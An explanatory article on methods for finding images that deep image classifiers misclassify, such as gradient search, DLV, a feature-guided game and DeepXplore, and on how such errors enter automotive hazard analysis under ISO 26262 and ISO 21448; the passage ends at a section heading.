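# Searching for images that deep classifiers get wrong, and using them in system safety analysis

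## Image classifiers, their errors and how engineers analyse a system's safety

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "car" or "clear road". A deep image classifier computes the label with a deep neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose settings are learned from example pictures rather than written by a programmer. Carmakers build such networks into driver assistance functions, where the label can determine whether the car brakes. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have searched for pictures that the networks get wrong, and safety engineers have tried to work out how these errors could affect the car or aircraft that uses the classifier.

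If an emergency brake relies on a camera, its classifier might label a picture "clear road" when a car has stopped in the lane ahead. A machine learning researcher would count this as one wrong label, but a safety engineer can't tell whether it matters without knowing how far away the stopped car is and what happens in the next second.

### What a classifier computes

An image classifier receives a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three brightness values, for red, green and blue. *SINVAD* (2020), a paper on generating test images, describes the classifier as a function that turns such a grid into a list of probabilities that add up to 1, with one probability for each possible label. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

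A classifier has layers between its input and its output. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes the results on. The last step in most classifiers is the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the raw scores for a picture are 2.0 for "clear road" and 0.5 for "stopped car", softmax gives 0.82 and 0.18, so the output is "clear road".

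The weights come from training. Developers collect a training set, often many thousands of correctly labelled pictures. For each picture they compute a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right label. If the picture above did contain a stopped car, the loss is −ln 0.18, about 1.7. Had the network given "stopped car" a probability of 0.95, the loss would be 0.05. An optimisation procedure called stochastic gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole set. No one defines a car for the network. The Bosch engineers Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, stress that such a network learns correlations between pixels and labels, not causal or semantic relationships. The same holds for detectors,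 which classify objects and also draw a box around each one.

To evaluate a trained network, developers compare its outputs with the labels of a test set, a second collection of labelled pictures kept out of the training. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) gives the usual error measures for a classifier with two labels. Suppose 1 means "stopped car" and 0 means "clear road". A false positive is a test image with label 0 and output 1, which means the classifier detected a car that is not there. A false negative has label 1 and output 0, which means it missed a car. The error rate is the total number of false positives and false negatives divided by the number of test images.

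A confusion matrix keeps the counts apart. This one belongs to an invented test set of 1,000 pictures, 100 of which contain a stopped car:

| | Output "stopped car" | Output "clear road" |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car in the picture | 92 correct | 8 false negatives |
| No stopped car in the picture | 12 false positives | 888 correct |

The error rate is only 20 in 1,000, or 2%, but the classifier misses 8 of the 100 stopped cars. A program that output "clear road" for every picture would miss all 100 and reach 90% accuracy, because most of the pictures show a clear road. The two kinds of error can also cause different harm. A false negative can end in a collision with the stopped car, while a false positive can make the car brake hard for no reason with traffic close behind.

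### What test accuracy leaves open

A camera image of 1000 by 600 pixels contains 1,800,000 brightness values, each with 256 possible levels. Dreossi and colleagues calculate that this allows 256 to the power 1,800,000 different inputs. That number has more than four million digits, so no test set covers a noticeable share of the possible inputs.

Most of those inputs look like television static and will never come out of a working camera. *SINVAD* gives the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. Filling such a grid at random almost always produces noise, not a digit. The valid inputs, meaning the images that belong to the task, therefore occupy a tiny part of the space. Nobody has a description of that part's boundary, and the network outputs a label for valid and invalid inputs alike. It is fairly easy to construct an image that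 looks like noise but that a network classifies as a cheetah with high confidence. Anyone who searches for errors therefore has to find images that are both valid and misclassified.

Accuracy is an average over the valid inputs. The 8 missed cars in the matrix may have nothing in common. One might be a motorcycle half hidden by a van, another a blurred frame, and another a picture taken through a dirty windscreen. Or all 8 may be white lorries in front of a low sun. The error rate is 2% in both cases, but in the second, the emergency brake is much less reliable than average for someone who commutes towards the sunrise.

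The average also carries over to the road only if the test images, the training images and the images on the road are independent samples from the same distribution, a condition Willers and colleagues take from statistical learning theory. Developers rarely meet it. Cameras record sequences, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and if such frames end up in both the training set and the test set, the score comes out too high. Teams that keep adjusting a network until it does well on the test set have in effect trained on it. Labellers make mistakes, and new vehicle models appear after the test is over. Rare dangerous situations are the hardest problem, because capturing them by chance would take a practically impossible number of driving hours, and adding them to the test set by hand violates the sampling condition.

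Some errors matter more for safety than others. Willers and colleagues describe a car at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. Common metrics give that miss the same weight as missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car. A miss in one frame may also be harmless, since tracking software can bridge the gap, while a miss in several consecutive frames is much more serious. If a camera missed a stopped car in 10% of frames and the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be one in ten billion. If the misses all come from drives into low sun, the first makes the next nine likely, and the true probability is many orders of magnitude higher.

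A network's softmax probabilities are an unreliable way to identify doubtful classifications, because they tend to be overconfident. When a network outputs 0.99 for "clear road", the road may be clear less than 99% of the time. In networks with one common type of activation function, the probabilities can also get arbitrarily close to 1 for inputs far from the training data.

### The missing specification

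Ordinary software has a requirement to test against. A sorting routine is right if its output contains the same items as its input, in ascending order, and a tester can check that for any input. The corresponding requirement for a classifier would be "output 'pedestrian' exactly when the image shows a pedestrian", but no one can write a formula for when an image shows a pedestrian. This is also why engineers use deep learning. Willers and colleagues observe that a rule-based program could recognise pedestrians if engineers could specify them in all their varieties. Dreossi and colleagues call the formal verification of learned components "somewhat ill-posed", partly because there is no agreed definition of correctness.

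No specification defines the right answer for every image, so a test set relies on people to label each one. A search for new errors goes beyond those labelled images and needs another way to decide that an output is wrong. It can use the label of a nearby image, since a photograph of a stopped car with a few altered pixels is still a photograph of a stopped car. Some researchers use a second network trained for the same task, because when two networks classify an image differently, at least one of them must be wrong. Others ask people to judge the images.

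All of these stand-ins can mislead. Altering enough pixels can remove the car from the image, two networks that learned from similar pictures can make the same mistake, and a viewer may be unsure what a dark blur at the roadside is. A failure image is only as reliable as the stand-in used to identify it, so the stand-in is the first thing to check when someone reports thousands of such images. Dreossi and colleagues instead put their formal requirement on the whole car, for which a minimum distance to the obstacle is easy to state exactly.

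### From a wrong label to a hazard

Safety engineers start from the harm a system can cause. They call a behaviour or state of the system a hazard if it can lead to harm in some situations. For example, a car failing to brake for a stopped vehicle in its lane is a hazard, because this is behaviour of the whole car and people can get hurt. The wrong label "clear road" is not a hazard by itself. A condition in the scene that triggers the error, such as the low sun, is called a hazard-triggering event.

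In the car industry the main reference for rating hazards is the standard ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization. Engineers who follow it rate each hazard, in each driving situation, on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and grades how likely the car is to be in the situation. E4 can stand for more than 10% of operating time.
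- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and grades how well the driver or other people can still avert the harm. C3 means that they mostly cannot.

A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Combinations that fall below A are marked QM, for quality management, and the standard requires no special safety measures for them. If none of the three class numbers is zero, their sum determines the entry: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

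Analysts at the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center applied this procedure to automated lane centering, the function that keeps a car in its lane, for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One hazard was that the system steers too little and the car leaves the lane. At 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, with an inattentive driver, they rated it S3, E4 and C3, which makes ASIL D. For systems designed to keep the driver engaged, they rated the same hazard only B, because they made a different assumption about the driver. The analysts cited one study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others in which drivers took about 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 100 km/h, a car covers 19 metres in the shorter time and almost 280 metres in the longer one. S3 and E4 would also be plausible ratings for a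 stopped car on a fast road. The ASIL would then be B if the situation is simply controllable for the driver (C1), C if it is normally controllable (C2) and D if it is difficult or impossible to control (C3).

Exposure grades how often the car is in a situation where a failure would be dangerous, not how often the failure occurs. An ASIL, which sets how much rigour the development needs, does not include the classifier's error rate. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, contrasts this with the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, under which hardware engineers combine severity with the probability of the mishap itself. Both approaches need numbers that are often missing for new technology, so experts estimate them, although people are bad at predicting rare events. Van Eikema Hommes concludes that without valid data the most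 conservative course is to rate by severity alone.

After identifying the hazards, engineers look for their causes. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. For each component, the analysts list the ways it can fail, the possible causes and the effect on the vehicle. For lane centering, the Volpe analysts listed 53 failure modes and 211 potential faults. In one failure mode, the control module calculates the steering torque wrongly, and the causes include a short circuit, corrupted firmware and a fault in the algorithm. A row for the emergency brake might have "classifier" as the component, "misses a stopped car" as the failure mode and "no braking" as the effect. The cause is harder to fill in because nothing has broken, but a failure image can at least supply a concrete entry, such as "white lorry, low sun".

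A fault tree works in the opposite direction. It starts from the unwanted event, here a collision with the stopped car, and branches down through AND and OR gates to the events that could cause it. Suppose the car also has a radar and brakes if either sensor reports an obstacle. A collision then requires both sensors to miss the stopped car, so an AND gate joins the two misses. If each sensor independently misses 1 obstacle in 100, both miss 1 in 10,000. But if half of the camera's misses happen in conditions where the radar also misses, both miss 1 in 200, which is 50 times as many.

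Van Eikema Hommes accepts such calculations only where engineers can show that the failures are independent, and sees a deeper limit in both methods, which do not work well for accidents in which every component works as designed. One of the same report's examples for severity ratings describes such an accident. A car leaves a highway on a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control on, the front radar has a limited view, and the car may run into the vehicle ahead even though the radar is not broken. A newer method, system-theoretic process analysis, treats safety as a control problem and identifies control actions that are unsafe in particular circumstances. The Volpe analysts used it to identify 1,005 causal factors for lane centering, and the largest group, 312 of them, was external disturbances.

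The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top claim might be that the emergency brake is acceptably safe on motorways in daylight. The conditions in which the system is meant to operate, here motorways in daylight, are its operational design domain (ODD). The engineers split the top claim into narrower ones until they can support each one directly with evidence, such as a test result. How to do this last step for classifiers is not settled. Willers and colleagues match nine safety concerns about deep learning with ten ways of reducing them, but acknowledge that it is still an open question when any concern has been reduced enough, because in many cases the threshold can't be derived analytically. Later guidance, notably the AMLAS method and ISO/PAS 8800, specifically covers safety arguments for machine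 learning.

### Malfunction and insufficiency

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and its stated scope excludes their nominal performance. If the camera cable works loose and the picture freezes, the car fails to brake because of a fault, and ISO 26262 applies. But the network may also output "clear road" in low sun when the camera, the cable and the computer are all in order and the network runs exactly as its developers trained it. ISO 26262 is of little help in this case because it is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe. A separate standard covers hazards that arise without a fault.

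ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers call SOTIF, fills the gap. It addresses "functional insufficiencies", in which a function works as built but is not good enough, because its specification is bad or its performance is too poor. An insufficiency can stay hidden for years until a triggering condition, the standard's term for an event that triggers a hazard, exposes it. ISO explicitly mentions machine learning. The standard covers emergency braking and driving automation levels 1 to 5, as well as foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. ISO leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards.

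The border between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is open to argument. It could be argued that a network that fails in low sun contains a systematic fault, which its developers introduced during training, and that ISO 26262 therefore covers it. ISO grants that this reading is possible but replies that the remedies differ, which is a sound practical reason to separate the cases. Engineers can deal with the loose cable by adding a check that detects a frozen picture. Low sun causes no fault that a check could detect, so someone has to discover the condition before engineers can retrain the network, add a sensor or restrict where the function may operate. ISO 21448 accordingly has separate clauses on evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and a search for failure images is a way of moving cases from the unknown group to the known. In July 2024 ISO marked the part of ISO 26262 that contains the hazard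 analysis for revision, and in October 2025 it did the same with ISO 21448.

### Whether an error exists, and how often it causes harm

One failure image proves that the classifier makes an error, provided the stand-in judged the image correctly, however many other images the classifier gets right. But the image gives almost no information about how often that error harms anyone.

A failure image and a classifier's error rate are not enough to work out how often a system will have a collision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car encounters a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 1,000 kilometres, and that 1 in 100 of those encounters happens in low sun. In low sun, the classifier misses the vehicle for long enough to matter in 1 case out of 5, and in 1 of 20 such cases neither the driver nor another sensor prevents a collision. Multiplying the four factors gives one collision every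 10 million kilometres. If there were no attentive driver or second sensor, and every such miss ended in a collision, there would be one every 500,000 kilometres, with the same failure image and the same classifier error rate.

The search cannot supply the missing factors either, because it selects pictures that are likely to fool the network. If 300 of 1,000 generated pictures do so, the 30% measures how well the search works. The error rate on the road could be a thousand times lower. Random driving would give an unbiased rate, but it may take an impractical number of kilometres to encounter the white lorry at sunrise even once. Engineers therefore need different kinds of evidence to find rare failures and to estimate how often the network fails on the road.

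## Small changes to a labelled image: two Oxford search methods

The easiest way to search for images that a classifier gets wrong is to make small changes to an image that someone has already labelled. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies, and a classifier that changes its output has made an error. Because the original label stands in for a specification, nobody has to look at the new images, so a computer can try a great many of them.

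Marta Kwiatkowska of the University of Oxford co-wrote two well-known papers that use this stand-in. One describes a tool that exhaustively searches a small region around an image and can, under certain conditions, prove that the region contains no errors. The other describes a method that works without knowledge of the network's weights.

### Local robustness

Let N(x) be the label that a network N outputs for an image x, and let η be a region of images around x. N is locally robust at x if N(y) = N(x) for every image y in η. The region usually consists of all images within some distance d of x. With brightness values scaled to run from 0 to 1, researchers measure the distance in four common ways:

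- L0 is the number of values that differ.
- L1 is the sum of the differences.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- L∞ is the largest single difference.

The choice of distance measure changes which images count as close. If all 1.8 million values in a camera image rise by 1/255, the L∞ distance is 0.004, but the L2 distance is 5.3. If one value changes from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same, both distances are 1.

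*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) adds to the definition a set of allowed manipulations, which should not affect the label, such as a scratch or a change in camera angle or lighting. A classification is then safe for the image, the region and the manipulations if no sequence of allowed manipulations inside the region changes the label. Huang and colleagues assume that a person would give every image in the region the same label. The user chooses the region and has to justify that assumption, for example from measured limits of human recognition.

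A network can be locally robust around an image and still label it wrongly, for example by outputting "clear road" for a stopped car and for every similar image. Local robustness also can't hold around every image. A picture of a stopped car can be turned into a picture of a clear road by changing one pixel value by one level at a time. If the network labels both pictures correctly, its output has to change at some step, and the images before and after that step are practically identical. Engineers can therefore only ask for local robustness around selected images, and each proof covers only one of them.

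### Following the gradient

Gradient search is the standard way to find a nearby failure image, and a linear classifier shows why it works so well. Such a classifier might compute a weighted sum of 1.8 million brightness values and output "stopped car" if the sum is positive. The weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001, and the picture scores 3, which softmax turns into a probability of 95%. Lowering every value with a positive weight by 1/255, and raising every value with a negative weight by the same amount, reduces the score by a tiny amount per value but by 1,800,000 × 0.001 × 1/255, or about 7, in total. The score falls to −4 and the probability of "stopped car" to 2%, although a viewer would see no difference.

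The direction of the changes is essential. If each pixel value went up or down at random by the same amount, the effects would mostly cancel. Assuming weights of equal size, the score would typically move by about 0.005, over a thousand times less than when every change pushes it the same way.

A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image it behaves roughly as if it were, and the gradient supplies the weights. The calculation that developers use to adjust the weights during training can also show how the loss changes with each brightness value of the picture. In the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, the new image is

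x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, c))

where J is the loss for the label c, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and ε is the size of the change. The repeated version takes a smaller step, recomputes the gradient at the new image and steps again. Any value that leaves the allowed region moves back to its edge. This takes longer, but it follows the curvature that a single step ignores.

Huang and colleagues point out that none of these gradient-based attacks is guaranteed to find a misclassified image in the region, even if there is one.

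### DLV: exhaustive search of a region

Huang and colleagues wrote a tool called DLV, short for Deep Learning Verification, to provide that guarantee. It relies on discretisation, which means replacing a continuous region with a grid of separate points. Digital images are already discrete, so in principle a program could check every image in the region. But even for a 28 by 28 pixel digit, where each pixel may stay as it is or move one level up or down, there are about 10 to the power 374 combinations. DLV cuts this down in several steps:

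1. It usually starts in a hidden layer, one of the layers between input and output, and selects the neurons whose values are furthest from the layer's average.
2. It gives each selected neuron a range and a step size, which together define a grid.
3. It splits the neurons into small groups, called features, and searches the groups one by one. On the paper's way of counting, 150 neurons allow 2 to the power 150 combinations, but 30 groups of five allow only 30 × 32 = 960.
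4. For the grid points, it uses Z3, a program that solves systems of logical and arithmetic constraints, to find an input image that would produce those neuron values. If the network gives that image a different label, the search ends.
5. If no label changes, DLV moves to the next layer. There it computes a region that covers the previous one and smaller steps that can reproduce the previous steps, and it continues in this way to the output.

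A toy network with two inputs shows why searching the deeper layers helps. Huang and colleagues trained it to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve, and its accuracy exceeded 99%. They then searched a square around the point (3.59, 1.11) with a grid of nine points. The network gave all nine the same label, although the curve ran through the square. DLV detected the change of label only with the finer grid in the first hidden layer.

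The nine-point search was exhaustive and still missed the error. A guarantee for the whole region requires "minimal" manipulations, steps so small that the search can't miss a change of label between two neighbouring grid points. A search that finds no change of label proves that the network is locally robust in the region if the steps are minimal, but only that the grid points keep their label if the steps are larger. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical and that they can't confirm in theory that their steps are minimal. Steps of one brightness level in the input image would qualify, but a full search at that resolution takes far too long. Splitting the neurons into groups adds the assumption that the groups act independently.

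Even a complete guarantee covers only one image, the selected neurons and the selected range. A failure image from DLV is much easier to trust than such a guarantee, because anyone can run the network on it and compare the labels.

The experiments ran on a laptop, and they are now mainly of historical interest. Huang and colleagues tested four image networks:

- For MNIST digits, the network had 600,810 parameters (weights and other learned numbers) and over 99% accuracy. DLV could change 150 of the 21,632 neurons in the first layer, and for most images it found a wrong label after changing fewer than 100. With at most 40 changes, it got through the whole network for some images and reported them safe.
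- For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network had 1.25 million parameters. Each failure image took between a few seconds and 20 minutes.
- For German traffic signs, DLV turned a stop sign into a speed limit of 30 in about 20 minutes. It took only seconds to turn a speed limit of 80 into one of 30, and the network gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.99.
- VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. DLV changed 6,346 of the 3.2 million neurons in its second layer, and a street sign became a "bird house". For another street sign it found nothing with 20,000 neurons.

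The last result covers about 0.6% of that layer, so it is far from a proof that the second sign is safe. Huang and colleagues write that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images.

They also compared DLV with quicker methods on 500 MNIST images. The one-step gradient method made the network misclassify 17.5% of the images with ε = 0.1 and 97.2% with ε = 0.4, a very visible change. DLV succeeded on 52.3% with 75 neurons and 98% with 450. JSMA, which changes the pixels with the most influence on the output, succeeded on 99%, and its failure images were much closer to the originals, with a mean L2 distance of 0.11 against 0.27 for DLV. Someone who only wants failure images therefore has little reason to choose DLV.

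### The feature-guided game

Gradient search, JSMA and DLV all need the network's weights, which a car manufacturer may not get from a supplier. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) proposes a search that needs only the labels and probabilities the network outputs.

Wicker and colleagues use SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), an older image-processing algorithm with no neural network, to decide which pixels to change. SIFT finds spots that are lighter or darker than their surroundings and records each one's position, size and strength. The researchers turn each spot into a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on it, with a width set by the spot's size, and weight the distributions by strength to map the pixels worth trying. In a street scene, a lit traffic light would get a high probability and an empty sky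 a low one. The researchers consider SIFT a reasonable proxy for human perception.

The search is a two-player game. Player I picks a spot, and player II picks pixels in it and makes them brighter or darker. They take turns until the label changes or the image is more than a distance d from the original. If the label has changed, the reward is 1 divided by the distance from the original, so player I scores highest with the smallest change. Player II can cooperate, work against player I or choose at random. If player II cooperates, the best play leads to the closest failure image that the game's moves can reach.

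Wicker and colleagues estimate around 50,000 to the power 100 game states for photographs of the size used in ImageNet, the large collection on which VGG16 was trained. They therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used for board games. In each round, the program follows the most promising moves so far, adds new moves at the end, plays randomly from there until the game ends, and passes the reward back to all the earlier moves. It explores moves with a high average reward more in the next round. The method converges on the best play if it runs until the whole tree is explored, but in practice the user sets a time limit.

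Wicker and colleagues also give conditions under which the game would prove safety. The game only visits images on a grid with step τ, so a proof has to rule out errors between the grid points. They use a Lipschitz constant ħ, which limits how fast the network's probability can change with distance, and ℓ, which is the smallest change in probability that accompanies a change of label. If τ is at most 2ℓ/ħ, an image half a step from a correctly classified grid image is too close to have another label.

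Both numbers are hard to use. Two images on either side of a decision boundary can have nearly equal probabilities, which makes ℓ tiny. Wicker and colleagues suggest, among other options, estimating ℓ from training and test images, which can therefore give a value that is far too large. The proof also requires the half-step neighbourhoods to cover the entire region. An image with 37,632 values can be half a step off the grid in every value, which is an L1 distance of 37,632 half steps.

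On 1,000 MNIST images, with one minute for each, the game-based search needed to change 14.1 pixels on average to cause a misclassification. An optimised JSMA needed 17 to 20, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients and is much slower, needed 8.5.

One test used the network that won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard camera images, with an accuracy above 90%. Its input has 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values each. The game changed the label of an image by altering 4.85 values on average, equivalent to fewer than two pixels, and took 0.3 seconds. Wicker and colleagues then took the 500 images that the network had not labelled green and got it to label all of them green, altering 3.23 values on average, equivalent to just over one pixel. In one example, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

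### What verifiers can handle now

Proofs of local robustness have become far more practical since DLV. The leading tools no longer search a grid. They compute lower and upper bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, starting from the lowest and highest value each pixel may take. If the lowest possible score of the right label is higher than the highest possible score of any other label, the network is locally robust throughout the region, including between grid points. Otherwise the tool picks a neuron and computes tighter bounds separately for the cases where that neuron is active and where it is inactive, a procedure called branch and bound.

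Since 2020, an annual competition has measured how far this gets. The networks that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list range from artificial test networks with as few as 100 parameters to VGG16 with its 138 million. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of the next round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are the scores of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on five groups of image classifiers:

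| Classifier | Parameters | Tasks | Proved robust | Failure image found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

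VGG16 was the largest network that DLV could only partly explore. The 18 proofs cover changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes per task. Vibecheck, the verifier that placed second overall, proved 16 of the 18. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. No tool proved any of the traffic sign tasks, although these networks are about a hundredth of the size of VGG16. Their weights and neuron values are mostly rounded to +1 or −1, and the tasks allowed changes of up to 15. The vision transformers, small versions of a design common in current image models, have only two or three layers, and the permitted change was only 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. That claim needs some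 caution. The designers had removed the images for which they could find a failure, so a false proof would be hard to notice, and ACT lost points for ten wrong results on other tasks.

Developers can also train a network so that proofs become easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list one such network for CIFAR-10 that classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. On 66% of the test images, it is also provably robust to changes of 2/255 per value. A network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255 classifies only 57.2% of test images correctly and 35.5% with provable robustness to those changes, so neither network is accurate enough for a car to rely on.

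### Whether worst-case changes matter for safety

Many safety engineers care about rain, glare and dirt rather than attackers, and the SOTIF standard excludes attacks. They could reasonably ask why they should worry about a pattern of pixel changes that only an optimiser would find. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, says that such changes rarely occur by chance unless they are large. In the linear classifier above, random changes of one level would have to move the score by about 570 times their typical effect to flip the label.

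Another complaint is that researchers chose the region for convenience. *Position* (2025), a security-based critique of research on certified robustness, attributes the appeal of small-distance attacks partly to how easy they are to construct and how many kinds of system they affect. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls the fixed-distance region a natural starting point, but criticises it for treating all directions and all images alike.

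Changing every value in a car's camera image by 1/255 gives an L2 distance of 5.3, and no one would notice. A distant pedestrian may cover only 10 by 20 pixels. Changing the 600 colour values in those pixels by 0.2 each gives a distance of 4.9, which could be enough to make a pedestrian in dark clothes blend into the road. An L2 region that includes the first change therefore also includes the second, which may invalidate the label. Low sun alters most of the picture by far more than either change and falls outside the region.

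Defenders of worst-case analysis reply that it does not require an attacker. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes it as measuring the subtlest disturbance that breaks a system, and argues that tests on known cases give no guarantee about untested ones. This is a good argument for proofs, because if a network is provably robust to every change of up to 2/255, sensor noise below that level can't flip the label, whatever its pattern. It is a weaker argument for treating each failure image as a danger, because one bad pattern among an astronomical number is little evidence of how often noise will produce it.

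Wicker and colleagues challenged the claim that such images are harmless because they stop causing errors when the camera moves. They altered a photograph of a traffic light in Oxford, printed it and photographed the print from several angles and distances. The object detector YOLO still misclassified the traffic light, for example as an oven or a microwave. This rebuts the claim, though only for a handful of pictures, and someone still had to make the print. The researchers also admit that their examples are somewhat artificial, since a real controller would have other sensors.

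The one-pixel errors are harder to dismiss, because a camera can develop a stuck pixel that is bright in every frame. The danger would depend on at how many of the 12,544 positions in the traffic light image a bright pixel changes the label. Setting each pixel to white in turn would give that number, but the average size of the smallest successful change does not.

For a hazard analysis without attackers, it is more useful to answer the objection by building the region from changes that occur in operation. Huang and colleagues' definition allows this, although their experiments used numerical steps on neurons. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition builds regions from camera movement in indoor scenes, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 tasks and found failures in six. The movements are minute, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a car at 100 km/h travels over 90 centimetres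 between frames recorded at 30 per second.

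## Disagreement between networks as the sign of an error: DeepXplore

The Oxford methods rely on an image's existing label for the right answer, so they can make only small changes to the image. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the same image to several networks trained for the same task and treats any disagreement between them as the sign of an error. Because a program can detect disagreement without the right answer, this method needs no label and isn't limited to small changes.

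Software engineers call this differential testing. They have tested C compilers this way for years, compiling the same program with several compilers and looking for a bug whenever the compiled versions behave differently.

### How the search works

DeepXplore starts from an unlabelled image, the seed, which all the networks put in the same class c. It picks one network j at random and changes the image by gradient search to increase

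Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives class c for image x, and the sum runs over all networks except j. The first two terms therefore reward images that network j no longer assigns to class c but the other networks still do. In the last term, f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test image has activated so far, meaning its output has never exceeded a threshold t. Pei and colleagues added this term because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same underlying error. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each goal.

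The program repeats four steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels.
2. It adjusts the gradient so that the change to the image stays realistic.
3. It multiplies the gradient by a step size and adds it to the image.
4. If network j now outputs a different class from the others, it saves the image, records the newly activated neurons and takes the next seed.

It stops when the saved images have activated the share of neurons that the user asked for.

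In step 2, the program can change the image in three ways. To imitate a change in lighting, it averages the gradient over the whole image and brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount, depending on the sign of the average. To imitate an object in front of the lens, it changes only the pixels in one small rectangle. To imitate dirt on the lens, it darkens several tiny patches.

Under the lighting constraint, an image with 256 possible brightness levels has at most 510 uniformly brighter or darker versions, so a program could try them all without using a gradient. Pei and colleagues show examples of all three kinds of change, but they used only lighting in the rest of their image experiments.

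### An example with three networks

Suppose networks A, B and C classify a road image as "stopped car" or "clear road". All three output "stopped car" for the seed, and the program picks C as the one that should depart. With λ₁ = 1 and no neuron term, the objective is A + B − C, where each letter stands for that network's probability of "stopped car". In this invented case, C is more sensitive to darkness than the other two, so the averaged gradient is negative and the program darkens the image by 10 levels at a time:

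| Image | A | B | C | A + B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 levels darker | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| 20 levels darker | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 30 levels darker | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1.19 |

In the last row, C's probability is below 0.5, so C outputs "clear road" and the program saves the image.

The neuron term can work against the disagreement term. Suppose the selected neuron's output falls by 0.3 with each darkening step. With λ₂ = 0.1, this lowers the objective by 0.03 in the first step, less than the 0.06 gained from the disagreement, so the program still darkens the image. With λ₂ = 1, it lowers the objective by 0.3, so the program brightens the image instead and may never reach the point where C disagrees with the other networks.

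### What the search found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five data sets. They drew 2,000 seeds from the test set for each run and counted the inputs that caused a disagreement:

| Task | Networks | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
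| Steering angle from a road image | Three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Malicious PDF files | Three small networks | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Malicious Android apps | Three small networks | 2,000 for each |

On a laptop, the program took about a second on average to find each disagreement. LeNet-5 classified 98.96% of the ordinary test digits correctly, but this high accuracy gave little protection against a change in brightness. Because the search was directed, the counts don't measure how often daylight would cause these errors.

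The best-known example comes from DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images. It correctly steered left for one image but steered right for a slightly darker version. The network only computed a steering angle for one recorded frame, with no car moving, although Pei and colleagues write that the car "crashes into the guardrail". Whether a real car would have hit the rail depends on the frames that followed and on how fast the steering responds. For a hazard analysis, the image supports an entry such as "wrong steering direction in reduced light", but the consequence still has to be worked out.

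The researchers also retrained the three digit-recognition networks with 100 of the new images, labelling each image by majority vote among the networks. This improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than retraining with the same number of random or adversarial images.

### Where disagreement misleads

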